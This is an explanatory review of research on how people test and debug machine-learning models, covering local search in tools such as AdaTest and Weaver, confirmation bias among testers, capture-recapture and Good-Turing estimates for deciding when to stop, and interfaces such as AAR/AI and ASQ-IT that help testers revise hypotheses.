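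The check is more lenient than it sounds, because the software looks at many short stretches of the scores and uses the one where errors rise most steeply. Errors will rise in some stretches by chance. The researchers had also removed all errors that didn't belong to one of the experts' groups, so the errors in the test data were tidier than a real model's.

None of these studies compared people who saw counter-evidence with people who didn't, and none counted how many of people's hypotheses were correct. Researchers still mostly evaluate such tools in other ways. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures how consistently each group's members come from the same known failing slice. The experts in *VibE* (2025) praised its search function for validating hypotheses, and one called it "sufficient" for doing so quickly, but their praise doesn't show that the hypotheses were true. In *HiBug2* (2025), practitioners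 said which of two tools they preferred. One criterion was how useful a group was for debugging, and matching the failures that participants already expected counted in a group's favour.

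## Do testers keep searching near the failures they have already found?

A tester can test a language model without a fixed set of labelled examples by writing a sentence, seeing what the model does with it and deciding what to write next. Her choice of inputs is almost unlimited, and once one causes a failure, the easiest next step is to try something similar. Looking for new failures only among cases similar to those already found is called local search. It can produce a long list of failures and still have low coverage, which is how much of the range of possible failures a search has examined.

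Testers do keep searching near the failures they have already found, at least with the tools researchers have studied. It's less clear whether this is a mistake, because a tester with half an hour may find more failures near the first one than anywhere else.

### How AdaTest climbs towards failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, turned local search into a procedure. Their tool, AdaTest, uses one language model to write tests for another. A test is an input with an expectation. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The tester keeps her tests in folders called topics, and each round of testing has five steps:

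1. The tester opens a topic that holds a few tests. The model may pass all of them.
2. AdaTest picks seven tests, favouring those that the model fails or nearly fails, and lists them in a prompt for the language model GPT-3. The worst failures usually go last, where they influence GPT-3's output most.
3. GPT-3 continues the list with new tests, typically 25 to 150 of them.
4. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly it did.
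5. The tester reads the top few and saves the useful ones, which can then go into the next prompt. She discards any with a wrong expectation, such as a complaint that the classifier rightly labelled negative.

One tester wanted negative sentences that the classifier would mistake for positive ones, and saved these suggestions one after another:

| Suggested test | Model's confidence that it is positive |
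|---|---|
| "This is not good" | 0 |
| A longer complaint, about a pizza | 0.28 |
| A similar complaint, about escargot | 0.6 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 |

Ribeiro and Lundberg use the term hill climbing for testing in which each round starts from the worst results so far. A tester can get from a sentence the model handles correctly to a serious failure in a few steps.

AdaTest helps testers find failures faster. Ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and an older text generator. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which testers write sentence templates. Another 24 people, with no technical background, tested a classifier for toxic comments and found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as with a plain interface that showed the model's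 output while they typed. They always used the plain interface first, so practice may explain some of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

These experiments measured how fast people found failures within a topic. The researchers chose the topics and asked people to find as many failures as possible in each. The researchers didn't count near-duplicates, but they counted twenty failures from one part of a topic the same as twenty from all over it.

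People can still search more widely with AdaTest than they do unaided. One bilingual speaker looked for gender mistakes in translations from English to Portuguese. Working alone, they combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and professions, and found 4 failures. With AdaTest they found 32 failures, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates. This was only one person, but it suggests that people may search even more locally without a tool's suggestions.

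### What keeps the search in one place

AdaTest builds its prompts almost entirely from the topic that the tester has open, and within that topic it gives the most weight to tests with high failure scores. To keep this from becoming repetitive, Ribeiro and Lundberg made the tool add random noise to the scores and randomly skip tests a quarter of the time, so that one striking early failure doesn't lead every prompt. The tool also penalises tests that resemble those already in the prompt, so that testers don't "get locked into a single style of test".

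These safeguards vary the sentences within a topic, but the tester still has to choose the topic. She can ask for new topics, or for tests that fit none of her existing ones. But Ribeiro and Lundberg warn that few of the tests suggested at such a general level may be usable, and that suggestions get more accurate as topics get narrower. A tester who wants a steady supply of failures therefore has more reason to move from immigration to a narrower topic, such as undocumented workers, than to an unrelated one, such as sarcasm.

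### Weaver's map of things to test

In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) argue that most model testing stays near problems testers already know about. They built Weaver, a tool that shows testers a map of related concepts to choose from.

The tester types in a seed concept, such as "online toxicity". Weaver then sends a language model requests based on 25 relations from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, including requests for types of online toxicity, its causes, its consequences and the ways people carry it out. Each answer becomes a branch of the map, such as "spreading misinformation" as a way of being toxic online. Weaver repeats the process for the answers to produce a map of about 500 concepts in two layers, and the tester can expand any branch further.

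Few testers would read 500 concepts, so Weaver starts by recommending ten. Ideally these would be the set G′ of ten concepts that maximises

w_E(G′) + α × w_V(G′).

w_E is the sum of the distances between all pairs of concepts in the set, w_V is the sum of each concept's relevance to the seed, and α is a positive number that sets how much relevance counts. Weaver measures distance by comparing the concepts' embeddings. For relevance, it uses a small language model to score how plausible it is that the concept "often occurs in the context of" the seed.

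Suppose the seed is "climate change", and Weaver has room for only two concepts and is comparing three pairs (the figures are invented):

| Pair | Distance | Total relevance | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising sea level, sea temperature | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| Rising sea level, waste management | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| Rising sea level, chess openings | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 1.05 |

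With α at 1, the second pair scores highest because its concepts are far apart and both relate to the climate. With α at 0.1, relevance hardly counts, and the tester gets chess openings. Checking every possible set of ten would take too long, so Weaver starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes the one with the lowest sum of relevance and distances until ten remain.

AdaTest's suggestions depend on where the model has failed so far. Weaver's formula doesn't use failures, so it would recommend the same ten concepts whether a tester had found fifty failures or none.

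Yang and colleagues checked how complete the maps were by comparing maps for four tasks with lists of concepts from earlier research and from people testing without Weaver. On average, the maps contained 91 per cent of the listed concepts. The missing ones were either very specific or combined two ideas, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. The maps therefore include most of what people think of testing, but this comparison can't show whether they include failures that nobody thinks of.

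### What changed when testers had the map

Yang and colleagues then asked 20 graduate students to test ChatGPT on two stance-detection tasks. The model classified sentences as for, against or neutral towards feminism in one task and combating climate change in the other. Each student used Weaver for one task and a control version for the other, and the researchers balanced the order. The control version had no map, so students came up with concepts themselves. Both versions included AdaTest's test suggestions, which made the control roughly equivalent to AdaTest. For each task, students tested for 25 minutes and then spent five minutes choosing concepts worth testing in future, as a stand-in for a longer session.

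Students identified 57.6 per cent more concepts with Weaver than without it. The researchers grouped all the students' concepts into 41 clusters for feminism and 46 for climate change to measure how widely they ranged. Students covered 47.7 per cent more clusters with Weaver. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already visited and tended to refine old concepts instead of adding distinct ones.

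Even a random search would sometimes return to old clusters, so returning to them isn't by itself a sign of local search. Someone who picked 20 concepts at random from 41 equally likely clusters would reach only about 16 of the clusters, and their next pick would have about a 40 per cent chance of landing in one of those 16. The stronger evidence is that the gap between the two conditions widened as students identified more concepts.

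The comparison probably favoured Weaver in two ways. Students in the control condition had to think of a concept and type it in, while those with Weaver could select one from the map, so some of the difference may reflect how easy it was to add a concept. The researchers also formed the clusters with the same embedding model that Weaver uses to pick concepts that are far apart, so Weaver would tend to do well on a count based on those clusters.

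More coverage did not help students find more failures in the time available. They found about 11 failing tests on average with or without Weaver. The researchers expect Weaver's users to find more in longer sessions, once people without it run out of concepts, but they didn't test this. They also didn't count how many different bugs caused the failures, so we can't tell whether Weaver's users learned more about the model from the same number of failing tests.

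The map also drew attention away from some concepts. On the feminism task, students with Weaver looked at violence much more often than students without it, but they rarely looked at science and engineering, which the other students did explore. Yang and colleagues think the suggestions may have anchored them. The students may also have had less time for their own concepts because they had ten suggested ones to work through.

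The tester's first idea still matters because it determines the seed. In a separate case study, a practitioner was building a tool that explains unfamiliar code. Their first seeds, about the difficulty of summarising code in general, produced generic concepts. They then realised that the tool was mainly for novices working on data visualisation, and a seed about those novices' difficulties gave much better results. A seed based on a mistaken hypothesis could presumably produce detailed concepts about the wrong area.

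### Testers who asked for what they expected

AdaTest++ gives testers more control over what AdaTest suggests. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, added a box for typing requests, a tree showing how many tests passed and failed in each topic, and a "not sure" label. They also watched six researchers who study algorithmic harms test a sentiment classifier, and turned their strategies into five templates for requests:

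| Template | What the tester can ask for |
|---|---|
| T1 | Tests of a certain type about a certain subject, such as stereotypes about religion |
| T2 | Tests that use a particular phrase, with an example |
| T3 | Tests that fit a pattern with a blank in it, such as "They give their best effort but {fault}" |
| T4 | Tests similar to ones the tester has selected |
| T5 | A list of different kinds of test in an area |

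T4 is local search, but the tester chooses which failures to stay near. T5 is the one most clearly meant to suggest areas she hasn't thought of.

Six practitioners from a large technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested a sentiment classifier for bias related to people's identity, with a list of topics to start from. The other three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering system based on GPT-3, and had no such list.

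Rastogi and colleagues describe testers as working top-down when they start with a hypothesis and request tests for it, and bottom-up when a surprising result gives them a hypothesis. Testers of the sentiment classifier mostly worked top-down, probably because they already had topics to test, while testers of the question-answering system mostly worked bottom-up. One of the latter noticed that the system sometimes repeated the question as its answer, and opened a new folder for this kind of failure. That tester later found more examples while testing something else. Searching near known failures can therefore lead a tester to a new kind of failure by accident.

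Some testers explored a topic in depth, including one who followed religion as far as news about female Catholic priests, while others tried a topic briefly and moved on. Together the six created 27 topics, with only two overlaps. Three people spending half an hour each on the same task evidently examined mostly different things, so each must have left a lot untested.

A tester can also search many topics while pursuing a single hypothesis. One tester concluded that the sentiment classifier reacted negatively to explanations of socially stigmatised situations, then tried this idea in several topics, including domestic status and religion. Counting each topic as a new area would miss the hypothesis that connected them. Weaver's clusters have the same limitation because they group concepts by meaning, not by the bug that a test might reveal.

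Rastogi and colleagues call confirmation bias "a significant challenge" and give examples from three of the six testers. One suspected the sentiment classifier of bias against Mormons and requested sentences that showed such bias. This tester never asked for unbiased sentences about Mormons, which were also needed to find out whether the mention of Mormons made the difference. Two others were collecting evidence that the question-answering system couldn't do simple arithmetic. They ignored the sums it got right and didn't save them.

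One of these two used a method that was almost bound to find a failure. If the system got a sum right, the tester added another operation, such as "+ 5", and continued until it got one wrong. Each right answer was evidence against the hypothesis that the system couldn't do simple arithmetic, but a record of only the final failure wouldn't show how many right answers came before it. The same tester did much better when checking whether the system gave false proofs, asking it to prove both statements they knew were true and statements they knew were false.

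This evidence comes from more people than the colour theory in the bird-classifier study, but it is an interpretation of a few transcripts, with no control group. The researchers also told participants to look for failures, which gave them less reason to save anything the model got right. That instruction can't fully explain the behaviour, because participants saved more than 20 passing tests each on average, but it makes it hard to tell whether someone was avoiding counter-evidence or just following instructions.

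### Is staying close a mistake?

In the earlier example with 1,000 bird photos, the debugger could expect 12 or 13 errors among twenty atypically coloured birds, but only about one among twenty other photos. Testing more atypically coloured birds is the obvious choice if she quickly needs a convincing list of failures, but the one error among the other photos may be more useful than the other dozen if she wants to know what else is wrong with the model.

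Finding failures faster can also leave testers more time to look elsewhere. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) had 40 people test image models with a tool called AdaVision. The tool retrieved photos similar to earlier failures in one round, and only photos that matched the tester's description in the other. People found nearly twice as many failures when the tool used earlier failures. In that round, 12 of the 40 also found two or more kinds of photo on which the model often failed, compared with one person in the other round.

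The researchers had told everyone to switch to a new kind of photo after finding 8 to 10 failures. Testers who reached that number sooner could move on sooner, so local search combined with the switching rule may have produced better coverage. But the first round also included suggestions of new kinds of photo, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those suggestions from that of local search.

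Searching near known failures can also improve a tester's hypothesis. Testers using AdaVision saw how a strong image classifier handled further photos and adjusted their descriptions of its failures accordingly. When Gao and colleagues collected new photos matching those descriptions, the classifier failed on 28 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent of ordinary photos of the same objects. For photos matching captions generated automatically from clusters of errors, the failure rate was 7 to 9 per cent.

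Repairing a model requires many similar failures too. Ribeiro and Lundberg used an average of about 42 tests per topic to correct one model and 56 for another. They also found that a correction can cause new failures nearby. After they trained a sentiment classifier to stop treating neutral statements about immigration as negative, it labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. A tester who had moved on to another topic would have missed this. Similar examples help only up to a point, though. When the researchers used CheckList's templated sentences for the same purpose, increasing the number from 50 to as many as 500 gave similar results.

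Missing an area altogether can be a serious problem when the aim is to find distinct faults. *AdaT²* (2026) compares automatic methods of testing chatbots on an airline chatbot with eight planted faults. One method found all eight and another found five. The second method missed three mainly because it wrote few tests for the relevant boundaries, the points at which the chatbot's correct behaviour should change. It wrote 0, 3 and 1 tests for those boundaries, while the first method wrote 7, 13 and 13. The study had no human testers, but it counted distinct faults, unlike the Weaver experiment.

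Newer studies with people use image generators. In *Vipera* (2025), Huang, Eslami and colleagues gave 24 people with auditing experience a tool that combines a diagram of the generated images' contents with suggestions from a language model. Participants explored more prompts, images and criteria with this guidance than without it. Some tended to search broadly and others deeply, which suggests that local search is partly a matter of personal style. In *WeAudit* (2025), people often noticed harms they had overlooked when they compared images from different prompts, so searching further away can help testers understand examples they have already seen.

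Like stopping early, local search doesn't require a false belief. It becomes confirmation bias if a tester who has examined only immigration treats the failures she found as evidence that immigration is the model's main problem. The Weaver study recorded which concepts students explored but doesn't report how much they thought they had missed.

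## How can one tell a premature stop from a reasonable one?

A tester who stops while failures remain has not necessarily stopped too soon. Most models have some failures left in them, and sooner or later the next one costs more to find than it is worth. Stopping is premature only if further search was worth its cost. The rule is to continue while

p × h > c,

where p is the chance that the next look reveals a new kind of failure, h is the harm that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose checking another photo costs $2 of a debugger's time, and a new kind of failure would cost her company $500 if it reached users (the figures are invented). She should carry on as long as p is above 0.4 per cent. If p is 0.1 per cent she should stop, even if she is sure that something else is wrong with the model.

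A debugger usually knows c and can roughly guess h, but she rarely knows p because she can't see the failures she has missed. Even if she finds many failures, they may not be new kinds. The students who used Weaver found about as many failing tests with its map as without it, but they explored a much wider range with it.

The value of p also depends on where she looks. In the earlier example of 1,000 bird photos, p falls to zero among the oddly coloured birds once she knows all the colour problems. She is then right to stop opening photos of those birds, but she would be wrong to conclude that debugging is finished.

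### Planting bugs and counting them

The surest way to find out how much a search missed is to plant bugs in advance and count how many the tester finds, as Balayn and colleagues did with their bird classifier. Planted bugs can also help estimate how many real ones remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this idea to Mills, who proposed in 1972 adding bugs to a program before testing it. A tester who finds 5 of 10 planted bugs, along with 8 real ones, has presumably found about half of the real ones too, which suggests that there are about 16 in all.

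Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If so, the tester has found less than half of the real defects, and more than 8 remain. The same problem could arise with a model, since a cactus in every training photo of one species is probably easier to notice than a slight difference in lighting.

Researchers can also vary how many bugs they plant. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) did this with language models searching for security flaws in code. Qwen2.5-72B found 91 per cent of the flaws when each C file held one, but 39 per cent when each held nine. The paper describes this kind of decline as "giving up" after a few finds. A falling share doesn't prove early stopping, though, because a model that kept searching but overlooked more flaws would produce the same figures. People may also behave differently from language models.

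### Can people tell when they have finished?

None of this would be necessary if testers had a good sense of what they had missed. Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019) measured this sense directly in *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, though with knowledge bases rather than machine-learning models. A knowledge base is a collection of logical statements that people write by hand, such as "every research event has only people with degrees as speakers".

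The researchers planted five faults in each of two knowledge bases. They gave each of 29 computer-science students one of the knowledge bases and a description of what it was supposed to express. A tool listed more than 150 possible sets of faulty statements. Students shortened the list by writing test cases, which were statements that should or should not follow from the knowledge base. They then marked the set they believed was right.

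The 29 students found an average of 77 per cent of the faults, but only 10 found all five. On average, they were 83 per cent confident that they had marked exactly the right set, and the 19 who were wrong were slightly more confident than the 10 who were right. The successful students worked longer (33 minutes, compared with 26) and wrote more test cases (10, compared with 8).

Premature stopping can be at most part of the explanation. For 14 of the students, the right answer was among the top three on the list throughout. Ten of these 14 continued until the tool had eliminated every candidate but one, yet only 5 of the 14 marked the right set. About one in seven of the test cases students wrote was wrong, and a wrong test case can eliminate the right answer. Rodler and colleagues attribute many of the failures to careless reading of the description. Students who had misread it would have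 needed to recheck their work, and searching for longer might not have helped.

Software inspectors, who read documents or code to find defects, may be better judges of how much they have found. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) studied inspectors' own estimates of this in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*. According to Briand and colleagues, the median error was zero, so the estimates were about as likely to be too high as too low, but individual estimates could still have been inaccurate.

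### Comparing two testers

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many of a second catch already have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for failures. One tester's finds play the part of the marked animals, and another tester's finds are the second catch. If the testers find n₁ and n₂ types of failure, with m in common, the estimated total is

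N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the first tester finds 12 types and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first tester found 6 of the second tester's 10, so she has probably found about 60 per cent of all types. If her 12 are 60 per cent of the total, the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the testers have found 16 types, so about four remain unfound.

This only works if they searched independently. If both started from the idea that the model goes by colour, they would tend to find the same failures. With 9 types in common, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, and they already know of 13. They would wrongly conclude that nothing was left, because they had only searched the same places.

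Independent testers can also get false reassurance if some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose a model has ten obvious types of failure, which each tester has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and ten subtle ones, which each has a 10 per cent chance of finding. Each of two testers will find 10 types on average, and about 8 of these will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 12, roughly the number they have already found between them, although the true number is 20.

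### How well capture-recapture has worked

Briand and colleagues tested several capture-recapture formulas on requirements documents known to contain between 15 and 29 defects. Software professionals at a NASA centre had each read some of the documents. The researchers grouped these readers into every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate of the number of defects with the known number.

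The estimates were mostly too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula met the standard of a typical error of at most 20 per cent and no wildly wrong estimates. The formula the researchers recommend allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its median estimate was still 27 per cent too low.

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections by pairs and tested whether the estimates correctly indicated that a document needed another inspection. Chapman's version of the formula, which is adjusted for small numbers, led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. Never inspecting again is a weak baseline, because a literature review they cite found that inspections catch only 57 per cent of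 defects on average. Their simulation varied the difficulty of the defects and the ability of the inspectors, but neither represents two people following the same idea.

Most published inspection data show some dependence between inspectors' finds, and the strength of that dependence is closely related to the size of the error in the estimate. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that researchers had mostly evaluated the formulas and still needed experience of applying them.

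Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of a machine-learning model's failures. In ordinary software, *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) used the method to predict the total number of bugs when many online workers test the same program. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied it to reviews of work that people had produced with AI tools. In that case one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12, so the basic formula would have meant dividing by zero. Chapman's version is

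N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

which gives a total of 12, as if the second reviewer had found everything. But a reviewer who finds nothing can't provide any evidence about what the other one missed.

### Estimating from one random sample

A debugger who works alone can use the Good-Turing estimate to judge what share of further failing cases would be of a type she has not yet seen. She takes a random sample of failing cases, sorts them into types, and divides the number of types that appear exactly once by the number of cases in the sample. If 4 types appear once among 50 cases, about 4 / 50 = 8 per cent of further failing cases would be of a new type.

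The reason is that any of the 50 cases could have come last if she had opened them in a different order. The last case would have shown her a new type only if it was the only example of that type. Four of the 50 cases were the only example of their type. The estimate doesn't tell her how many types remain, but she can assess her progress without knowing that, as *STADS* (2018) points out for automated software testing.

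This gives her p, the missing term in the stopping rule. If she already has a list of failing cases, p is 8 per cent, and she can expect to find a new type after opening 12 or 13 more. If she has to check fresh photos and the model fails on one in ten of them, p is 0.8 per cent per photo, which is above the 0.4 per cent at which the debugger with the $2 photos should stop.

Fifty cases aren't many, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate, due to McAllester and Ortiz. With N independent cases, the estimate will be within

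1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the true chance with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 50 cases and 95 per cent confidence (γ = 0.05), this comes to 0.74, so the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 82 per cent. The formula covers the worst case, and the error will usually be much smaller. But it would take about 2,600 cases to guarantee an error of less than 10 percentage points.

A more serious problem arises if the cases aren't a random sample. Suppose the debugger's first failure led her to open the 50 errors among the oddly coloured birds, and she sorted them into three colour problems that each occurred many times. No type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though half of the model's 100 errors are of types she has never seen. The estimate is correct for what she would find if she kept searching the same way, but it doesn't cover the rest of the model. A tool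 like AdaTest creates the same problem because it builds new tests from earlier failures.

The result also depends on how she defines a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the estimate for a different purpose, warns that counting paraphrases as separate types makes the chance of something new look too high. She will have more types that appear only once if she lists "female grosbeak" and "yellow grosbeak" separately, and none if she puts everything under "colour".

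### Stopping when no new categories appear

Qualitative researchers, who sort material such as interview answers into categories, often stop when new examples add no new categories, a point they call saturation. Guides to error analysis for language-model applications now recommend much the same procedure. A developer reads logged conversations, notes what went wrong in each, groups the notes into categories, and stops when new conversations add no new categories.

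Stopping after a run of failures that shows nothing new is a sensible rule, and it makes people look at more than their first few cases. But such a run is weaker evidence than it seems that no new types of failure remain. If 8 per cent of failing cases are of a new type, ten in a row will contain nothing new 43 per cent of the time, and twenty in a row 19 per cent of the time. It takes 36 in a row to bring this below 5 per cent. The chance of stopping too early is higher still for a developer who checks after every case whether she can stop, because she has many chances to see such a run by luck.

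New categories may also keep appearing, but more slowly. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that the number of known failure types in a field grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If going from 50 failures to 100 adds three types, going from 100 to 200 would add three more, and so would going from 200 to 400. A long stretch without a new type would then be normal even when many remain to be found. The paper acknowledges, though, that a common model of how often different events occur would predict faster growth.

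*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter version of the rule that allows for repeated checking. After each test session, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. It works like a series of bets that this chance is below some level. The bettor loses money when a new type of failure appears and gains a little when none does, and only a large fortune counts as evidence that the chance is that low. A developer can check the limit as often as she likes and stop when it is low enough, with at most a 5 per cent risk that she has stopped too early.

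One study tested a method for deciding when to stop, using about 5,000 records of people working with coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. At first, about 15 per cent of sessions would have shown a type of failure not seen before. The method needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to establish that this figure had fallen below 10 per cent. When a language model did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 fully reliable labels, but it had to go through 8,943 sessions.

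A developer who reads 50 or 100 conversations can't tell much about what she has missed, even if she found nothing new in the last twenty. She may still be right to stop, because reading thousands more would take too long.

The method of Li and colleagues also requires test sessions that represent how people will use the system, or differ from that use in a known way. It treats all failures alike, so it helps with p but not with h. A failure too rare to appear in any realistic sample could still do enough harm to justify looking for it in another way.

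### What an experiment would have to record

The participant with the colour theory in the bird-classifier study may have stopped too soon, but nobody knows what a longer search would have found. To settle such a case, an experimenter would need to plant several bugs and record:

- when the participant found each bug, which cases they opened, and what they were looking for
- when they stopped, how much time they had left, and why they stopped
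- how likely they thought it was, on stopping, that another ten minutes would reveal a new bug.

The experimenter would also have to decide what a bug is worth, for instance by paying participants $3 for each bug they find and $0.20 for each minute they don't use. Everyone who stops early then has to continue for ten minutes. If they find one more bug each on average, they stopped too soon, because they gave up $3 to save $2. If only one in five finds another bug, stopping was reasonable, because the extra search was worth about $0.60 per person, less than the $2 saved by stopping. All participants should get the same request to continue, including those who have already found everything, since otherwise the request would be a hint that bugs remain.

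This would show whether people stop too soon, but not whether finding the first bug is the reason. To test this, some participants would need a copy of the model without the first bug, like the X-rays without the added nodule. If they search longer and find the second bug more often than the other participants, finding the first bug is at least partly responsible. Participants' estimates on stopping would help to explain why. People who found the first bug and underestimated the chance of another had misjudged how much was left, while those who estimated it about right may have stopped because they no longer wanted to search.

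## Which procedures and interfaces make people revise a hypothesis or widen the search?

Three experiments give the most direct evidence. In each, some people used a procedure or tool to look for faults in an AI system, and others looked without it. Those with the help did better, but they usually also had more time, a richer display or more room to improve. The evidence for other procedures and tools comes from studies of programmers and number puzzles, or doesn't exist yet. A wider search also doesn't necessarily find more faults. Weaver's map led testers to more concepts but not to more failures.

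### Asking the same questions about every decision

The U.S. Army developed the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted it for one person judging an AI agent, a program that makes a series of decisions. A facilitator explains the rules of the review and what the agent is trying to achieve. The person then watches the agent play a few rounds of a game at a time and answers questions in this order:

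1. What do you think should happen in the next rounds?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why did it happen? (The person answers, notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and only then sees the agent's own explanation.)
4. Would you let the AI make these decisions for you, and what would you change about them?

After the last round, the person reviews the whole session in a questionnaire.

Writing down a prediction before seeing the result makes some sense as a remedy for biased reading, because it makes it harder for people to claim afterwards that they expected whatever happened. This would be most useful against a vague hypothesis like "it goes by colour", because they would have to say which photos the model will get wrong.

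Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Their 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent lose a version of StarCraft II in which two sides buy troops that fight along two lanes. The game paused twice, and each time participants saw part of the agent's search tree, a diagram of the moves it had considered, the positions it predicted would follow and its estimated chances of winning.

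Each tree contained five bugs, all errors in these predictions. In one bug, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. The researchers had found the bugs in the real agent but exaggerated nine of the ten, because people in pilot sessions had rarely noticed the subtle ones.

Participants earned one point for locating a bug and another for describing it. Recall is a person's points divided by the 20 available. Precision is their points divided by the maximum their reports could have earned, at two points each.

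| Average per person | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The recall figures are equivalent to fully finding 2.3 of the ten bugs with the review and 0.8 without it, so recall roughly tripled. Khanna and colleagues also say that people using the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of finding a bug with the review divided by the odds without it, and it makes the improvement sound larger than it was. The rise in recall came mostly from people making twice as many reports, and less from higher precision. The difference in precision was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

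It's hard to say which part of the procedure helped. Both groups predicted the agent's move before seeing it, so prediction can't explain the difference between them. In a later summary of the research, *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues confirm that they never measured the effect of prediction separately. The groups differed in four other ways. People using the review:

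- explained why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change
- had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the others moved around freely
- could label the problems they found
- spent significantly more time at both pauses.

The review may have led people to spend the extra time. Everyone could spend between 10 and 40 minutes at each pause, so people without the review could have searched for longer but mostly chose not to. If the review's questions kept people from stopping too soon, that is a benefit. But nobody tested whether an instruction to keep looking for another 15 minutes would have worked just as well.

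The rule about finishing a row probably improved coverage, because it stopped people from jumping to whatever looked most like the last problem they had found. A debugger can easily apply the same rule by going through a confusion matrix species by species.

The study doesn't show that the review made people revise their hypotheses. Participants wrote down predictions before they saw each diagram, and those using the review also wrote why they thought the agent had acted as it did, but Khanna and colleagues don't report whether anyone's ideas changed afterwards. In 70 cases, someone marked a possible problem and then labelled it as not a problem, which hints at revision. However, people without the review had no labels to compare these with. People who used labels naming a concept, such as "battlefield counting issues", tended to score higher, but this may be because they understood the game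 better.

People didn't find the task noticeably more demanding with the procedure, although 14 of the 65 never completed the questionnaire that measured this. Its main drawback is that it takes time, and the sessions already lasted two hours. Even with it, people missed more than three-quarters of what there was to find.

### Letting people ask for the cases they want

A debugger can test a hypothesis only if she can find the relevant cases. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a tool for finding them and tried it on an agent that drives a car along a simulated motorway. The user chooses conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car" and "ends in lane 4". The tool then shows up to four randomly chosen matching clips from a library of recordings, with more on request.

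The tool chooses randomly among clips of the car in a given situation, whether or not the agent then behaves badly, so a user who suspects lane 2 sees ordinary driving there as well as crashes. This avoids the problem in the snow example, where the display held mostly errors and so made snow look dangerous.

The researchers gave 13 graduate students an agent with a planted fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. The students saw two clips of this and wrote down what they thought triggered it. To test their ideas, eight used ASQ-IT, while the other five could browse 40 clips that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm had chosen as important and varied.

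Answers scored 3 points for naming the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several hypotheses, 1 for naming part of it and 0 for anything else. The final answer had to be a single hypothesis.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Fixed highlights (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first hypotheses | 2 | 4 |
| Came up with a new hypothesis while testing | 6 | 1 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
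| Average score before testing | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after testing | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Of the six ASQ-IT users who revised their hypotheses, four improved their scores and two kept the same score. Only one person in the other group came up with a new hypothesis, and their score fell. This is the most direct evidence so far that an interface can help people revise a hypothesis about what is wrong with an AI system.

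This evidence is still weak. If the tool made no difference, a gap as large as six of eight versus one of five would occur about one time in ten. The ASQ-IT users also had more reason to revise, because most of them started with the wrong answer.

The results look rather different when participants are split by their initial hypothesis. Six ASQ-IT users didn't have the exact trigger at first, and two of them found it. The other group had only one such person, who didn't find it, so there is almost no basis for comparing how well the groups escaped a wrong idea. The difference is clearer among people who started with the exact trigger. Both ASQ-IT users kept it, while three of the four people in the other group gave it up for a vaguer answer.

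Those three changed their minds, but in the wrong direction. One person in the highlights group said that even 100 videos of the same behaviour "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". An interface that makes people doubt their first idea without letting them test it could easily do more harm than good.

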